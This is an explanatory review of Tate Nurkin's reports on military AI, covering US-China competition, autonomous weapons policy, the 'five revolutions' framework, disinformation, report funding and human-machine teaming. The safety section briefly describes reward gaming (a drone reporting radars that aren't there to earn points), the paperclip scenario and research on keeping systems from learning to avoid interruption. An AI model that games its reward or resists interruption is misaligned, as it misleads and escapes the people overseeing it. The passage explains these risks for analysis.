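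Nurkin and Rodriguez worried a good deal about data, because machine learning systems improve with more of it. They cited a forecast that China would hold 28 percent of the world's data by 2025 and the United States 18 percent, almost the reverse of 2010. But they conceded that financial records would not help improve a drone swarm, and they wrote that no country had a built-in advantage in data. Computing power has since become at least as important in the rivalry. The paper lists semiconductors as an American strength worth protecting, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

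Nurkin and Rodriguez's advice on technology companies was a response to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. They wanted the government to argue that American institutions were "the good guys" and to point out that companies could help with logistics or detecting fake videos without building weapons. But they thought slow government purchasing, which Nurkin had already complained about in 2016, was a more common obstacle. Rodriguez had an interest in this part of the argument, because his firm looked for commercial technology that the defense industry could use and he was a director or adviser of eight venture-backed companies, as his biography in the paper discloses.

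In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to work on AI for weapons, which suggests that the industry's resistance has weakened. But in February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

The government took almost five years to produce something like the strategy Nurkin and Rodriguez had asked for, a national security memorandum on AI that President Biden issued in October 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes it as nearly 40 pages long and by far the fullest statement of American AI policy up to then. A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, is meant to speed up innovation and secure the country's technological advantage, according to OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive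 Edge*.

### Safety, ethics and international rules

Nurkin and Rodriguez judged each use of AI by its purpose and by who controlled it, and regarded the technology itself as neither good nor bad. They compared two uses of facial recognition. The singer Taylor Swift's security team had scanned concertgoers to find known stalkers, and reportedly kept no data on anyone else. Chinese authorities were using similar technology to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Nurkin and Rodriguez considered the first use far easier to defend, although they noted that scanning people without telling them had caused alarm.

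They use "safety" to mean that a system does what people intended. Many AI systems learn by trying to maximize a score, which engineers call a reward function. If the score leaves out something people care about, the system may score well while doing the job badly. For example, a drone that earns points for every radar it reports might learn to report radars that aren't there. Nurkin and Rodriguez cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's extreme version of this problem, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paper clips destroys the world to make more of them.

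Nurkin and Rodriguez also reported two reassurances. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had said that people would simply unplug a killer robot, and researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, had announced a "big red button" for stopping runaway AI. They doubted that these would comfort anyone who wanted a ban. The DeepMind work was also narrower than they suggested, because it was about training a system so that it does not learn to avoid interruption, which is only one part of keeping control.

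On autonomous weapons, they wanted more research and some international limits but did not call for a ban, and they did not expect fully autonomous "killer robots" to enter service soon. They wrote that Pentagon policy required a person "in or on the loop" of every weapon, with a senior review for exceptions. The policy actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more room for autonomy. In Ukraine, some drones can now lock on to a target and finish the attack after jamming has cut their radio link, though a person has usually chosen the target.

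Their model for an international agreement was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. They credited it with preventing the weaponization of space, but although it bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, it does not ban conventional weapons there or missiles fired at satellites from the ground. The comparison still supports their practical suggestion to begin by regulating certain uses of AI, or its use in certain places, and add to the rules later.

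This is in tension with the rest of the strategy. Nurkin and Rodriguez called for a "more risk-tolerant" approach to adopting AI and presented leadership in ethics partly as a way to gain advantage over China. A treaty needs China's agreement, and China has little reason to sign rules it thinks are meant to hold it back. Nurkin and Rodriguez also expected America's rivals to accept fewer limits, which is a reason to want a treaty but also to doubt that it would work.

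Progress since then has mostly consisted of voluntary commitments. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Three years later the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

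### Cooperation with Japan

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of US-Japan Defense Collaboration* (Nurkin and Hinata-Yamaguchi 2020), a brief published in April 2020, applied some of the same ideas to a single alliance. It recommended that the two countries work together on unmanned systems, AI and hypersonic missiles. Drones could watch Japan's distant islands while its armed forces struggled to find recruits, and Japanese companies were already strong in robotics and machine learning. But Japan's pacifist constitution, its trade with China and its defense spending limit of 1 percent of GDP all made large joint weapons programs difficult. Shorter projects on drones and AI would cause less alarm. The brief also recommended that the United States encourage Japan to develop its next fighter with Lockheed Martin. It favored closer ties with Japan, and Japan's embassy was a partner in its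 publication.

In December 2022, Japan chose Britain and Italy as its partners for the fighter and decided to raise defense spending to 2 percent of GDP. A year later it agreed with the United States to do joint research on AI for drones that would fly alongside the new aircraft.

### The five revolutions

Both papers distinguish between a technology, a capability (what a military can do with the technology) and the resulting effect. For example, an image-recognition program is a technology. It becomes a capability once analysts have the data, training and legal authority to use it, and the effect might be finding a missile launcher before it moves.

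In *The Five Revolutions*, Nurkin (2020) used this distinction to build a framework for following military innovation in Asia and the Pacific. He thought lists of important technologies were too vague, because "AI" covers many techniques and one kind of drone can do several jobs. So he sorted new developments into five areas by the effect a military wants. He called these areas revolutions because militaries are trying to make a large jump in each.

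| Area | What militaries want | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, processing and cognition | To notice threats sooner and understand them faster | Networks of sensors, AI that sorts intelligence |
| Human and machine performance | People and equipment that do more and last longer | Virtual training, exoskeletons, new materials |
| Manufacturing, supply chains and logistics | Equipment that is quicker to design, make and repair | 3D printing, digital design, predictive maintenance |
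| Communication, navigation, targeting and strike | To coordinate forces and hit targets sooner and from farther away | Hypersonic missiles, drone swarms, lasers |
| Cyber and information operations | To disrupt an opponent's networks and influence opinion, and to prevent the same at home | Malicious code, automated social media accounts, deepfakes |

Nurkin connected the framework to US Air Force colonel John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. When a navy hunts a submarine, for example, floating sensors pick up a sound (observe), and analysts or software compare it with the sounds of known submarines and work out where this one is heading (orient). A commander chooses what to do (decide), and an aircraft drops a torpedo (act). The results start the cycle again. A side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has understood the situation.

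The first area covers observing, orienting and deciding, and the fourth covers acting. Nurkin did not assign the other three areas to any step. Better training and maintenance help at every step, while disinformation can damage an opponent's ability to observe and orient.

Including "decide" is a small but significant change from *A Candle in the Dark*, in which Nurkin and Rodriguez wrote that AI was especially useful for speeding up the first two steps, observing and orienting. Their example was ATLAS, an Army targeting system meant to find and engage targets at least three times as fast as people could by hand. The time saved on those two steps would give people longer to decide whether to fire, but they would lose that benefit if the military also sped up the decision.

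Nurkin's reading of one of the report's main examples now looks too optimistic. In September 2020 the US Air Force announced that it had designed, built and flown a prototype fighter within a year using digital design, which Nurkin took as a sign of "revolutionary efficiencies" in cost and time. But the Air Force did not choose a company to build the actual fighter, now called the F-47, until March 2025, and it expects the first flight in 2028. Digital tools may well have shortened the design work, but they did little to settle later arguments over cost and requirements.

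The framework grew out of the four "capability revolutions" that Nurkin had used at Jane's in 2016, although the Atlantic Council called it new. According to his footnote, the four first appeared in the daily magazine of Eurosatory, a Paris arms fair, and he added cyber and information operations in 2019 and 2020.

### Electronic warfare and the limits of the categories

Nurkin admitted that the boundaries between the areas "are not always clean", and electronic warfare is his clearest example. Militaries use radio waves for communication, navigation and radar. Listening to an enemy's signals belongs to the first area, protecting one's own equipment from jamming to the second, and jamming the enemy to the fourth. Thomas Withington, a specialist Nurkin interviewed, said electronic attacks were also becoming a way to put malicious code into enemy networks. That would involve the fifth area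 too.

This makes the framework poorly suited to comparing how much China and Australia spend on each area, because an analyst would have to divide up the price of a jamming aircraft or count it several times. The framework works better for asking what a country plans to do with its equipment. Two countries might buy the same aircraft, one to protect its own bombers and the other to listen to its neighbors.

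### Disinformation and agreement among allies

In 2019 Nurkin and Rodriguez suggested that AI might affect American security most through the manipulation of society rather than through new weapons. They described a British energy executive who sent €220,000 to a fraudster after AI software imitated his boss's voice on the phone. A year later Nurkin warned that automated accounts were becoming harder to tell from people, and that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) would not stay easy to spot. He thought they could weaken a population's will to resist, or mislead the leaders who decide whether to fight. AI could also help detect fakes, but he wanted governments to teach the public about them too, as Australia and Singapore were doing.

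He was right about the technology. In early 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with fake colleagues. But there is still little evidence that a deepfake has decided an election or a battle. A fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared in March 2022, but it was crude and fooled few people.

Nurkin also called for allies to work together on the ethics and safety of new technology, along with training and technical standards, mainly because their forces have to fight together. For example, if an American drone identifies a target and passes it to an Australian ship, but the two countries have different rules about how a person must check the identification, the ship may have to repeat the work or refuse to fire. In the Atlantic Council's *Nurkin discusses the Five Revolutions on Armada International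 podcast* (2021), he added that some agreement on how to use these technologies would help counter their worse uses. He did not say what the common rules should be.

### Revolution or evolution?

Heinz-Dieter Jopp reviewed the report in *Militärische Entwicklung Indo-Pazifik* (2021), written for a German journal of strategic studies. He found it very helpful, especially on manufacturing and supply chains, but considered the changes evolutionary rather than revolutionary, because new military technologies take years or decades to develop and opponents find ways to limit them. He took the same view of the drones used in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, though the press had called them revolutionary. In his view, the changes would be revolutionary only for a country that had not researched or introduced such systems for years.

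Nurkin's caveats answer part of this. He described revolutions that militaries are trying to achieve, so he did not have to show that they had already happened. He also wrote that a breakthrough is of little use without new organizations, training and ways of fighting. At the launch, he again stressed changes in organizational culture and purchasing, according to *Foreseeing the future of warfare* (Siegel, 2021). All these changes take time, which is close to Jopp's own view.

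But Nurkin did not say how large an improvement must be to count as a revolution. He mentioned some countermeasures, such as defenses against hypersonic missiles, but did not consider how much of the gains they might cancel out. The war in Ukraine has mostly supported Jopp on this point. Russian jamming made American GPS-guided artillery shells much less accurate, and both sides then began controlling drones through long fiber-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. Nurkin's framework is useful for describing what militaries want, but "revolution" is too strong a word for many of the improvements they have made.

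### Who paid for the report

Thales, a French defense and electronics company, funded *The Five Revolutions*, and Nurkin thanked it in the acknowledgments. The Atlantic Council's page for the launch event, *The five revolutions* (2020), described the report as "produced in partnership with Thales USA". Alan Pellegrini, who ran Thales in North America and sat on the Atlantic Council's board, helped open the event.

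Under the Council's policy on intellectual independence, authors are solely responsible for their analysis and recommendations. Donors do not determine the conclusions and do not necessarily endorse them. The report recommends no Thales product, and there is no sign that the company changed the text. But Thales sells radars, sonars, secure communications and electronic warfare equipment, so it could gain if governments accept the report's general message that these fields matter more now. Readers can take the disclosed funding into account, though it does not show whether the Council would have chosen the subject without the money.

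### Human-machine teaming

Nurkin returned to military AI in May 2022 with Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University. *Eye to Eye in AI* (Konaev and Nurkin, 2022) covers how to develop AI for national security and defense. A year later, he and Julia Siegel, a former research intern on *The Five Revolutions*, wrote about using AI in combat. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) examines how people and AI systems can share military tasks.

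The usual example is the "loyal wingman", a drone that flies with a crewed fighter. The pilot gives it a job, such as scouting ahead, and it works out how to fly there and reports what it finds. The pilot can then decide whether to attack. This lets one person cover more of the sky, while the drone takes the greatest risks. The web edition, published on 14 August (Atlantic Council, 2023), uses a wider definition that also includes AI agents with no physical form, so an officer who plans a supply route with a software assistant is also part of a team. According to ExecutiveGov's *Atlantic Council Report*, the paper called on the Pentagon to clarify and widen its own definitions in the same way.

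They favored moving quickly, warning that militaries must adopt human-machine teaming "or risk conceding military edge" to competitors that use AI well. Their subtitle describes how to do this: by demonstrating the value of teaming, experimenting with new capabilities and speeding up adoption.

Teaming keeps a person involved, but how much control that person has can vary widely. In 2019 Nurkin and Rodriguez divided military AI into systems that help people, systems that replace them in dull or dangerous work, and systems that exceed them, such as swarms that react faster than anyone could. Human control is easiest to keep in the first group. A pilot with one drone can check what it reports, while someone responsible for 200 can set the mission and perhaps call it off but cannot review each choice.

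Trust is difficult for a similar reason, since people can have too much or too little of it. A pilot who doubts everything the drone reports will lose time checking it. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, partly because their crews relied too much on the automated system. Operators can learn from experiments when a system is likely to be wrong, so Nurkin and Siegel were right to make experiments part of adoption. The pressure to keep up with a rival makes this harder, because testing is one of the easiest things to cut short.

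The technology has advanced quickly since then. *The Five Revolutions* opened with an AI pilot that beat a human pilot in five simulated dogfights in August 2020. In 2023 the US Air Force had an AI system fly a modified F-16 against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard. Two American drones designed to accompany fighters made their first flights in 2025. That December, Australia's MQ-28, a loyal wingman whose prototype Nurkin had mentioned in 2020, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile.

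The wider definition has also held up well, because much of the military's AI is now software assistants. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform offering commercial AI models to its roughly three million personnel. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it pushed for speed more strongly than Nurkin had, judging that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend.

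Newer Atlantic Council reports show the institution's position, which may differ from Nurkin's. In a June 2026 report, the co-chairs of its AI commission described AI as the defining technology of the era and warned of the consequences of failing to lead (Atlantic Council, 2026). Another Atlantic Council report, on adopting AI in the military, recommends testing systems in battlefield conditions absent from their training and making clear who has authority over them. It calls for troops to use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". The acknowledgments include thanks to Leidos, a large defense contractor, and Primer AI, which sells AI software to the military.

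The Atlantic Council has also worked with NATO's chief scientist on how AI could affect a crisis. According to that work, using AI does not by itself make nuclear war more or less likely, but AI's speed and opacity leave more room for error and miscalculation. Nurkin and Rodriguez gave a similar warning in 2019, when they expected the weapons to develop faster than agreement on new rules.
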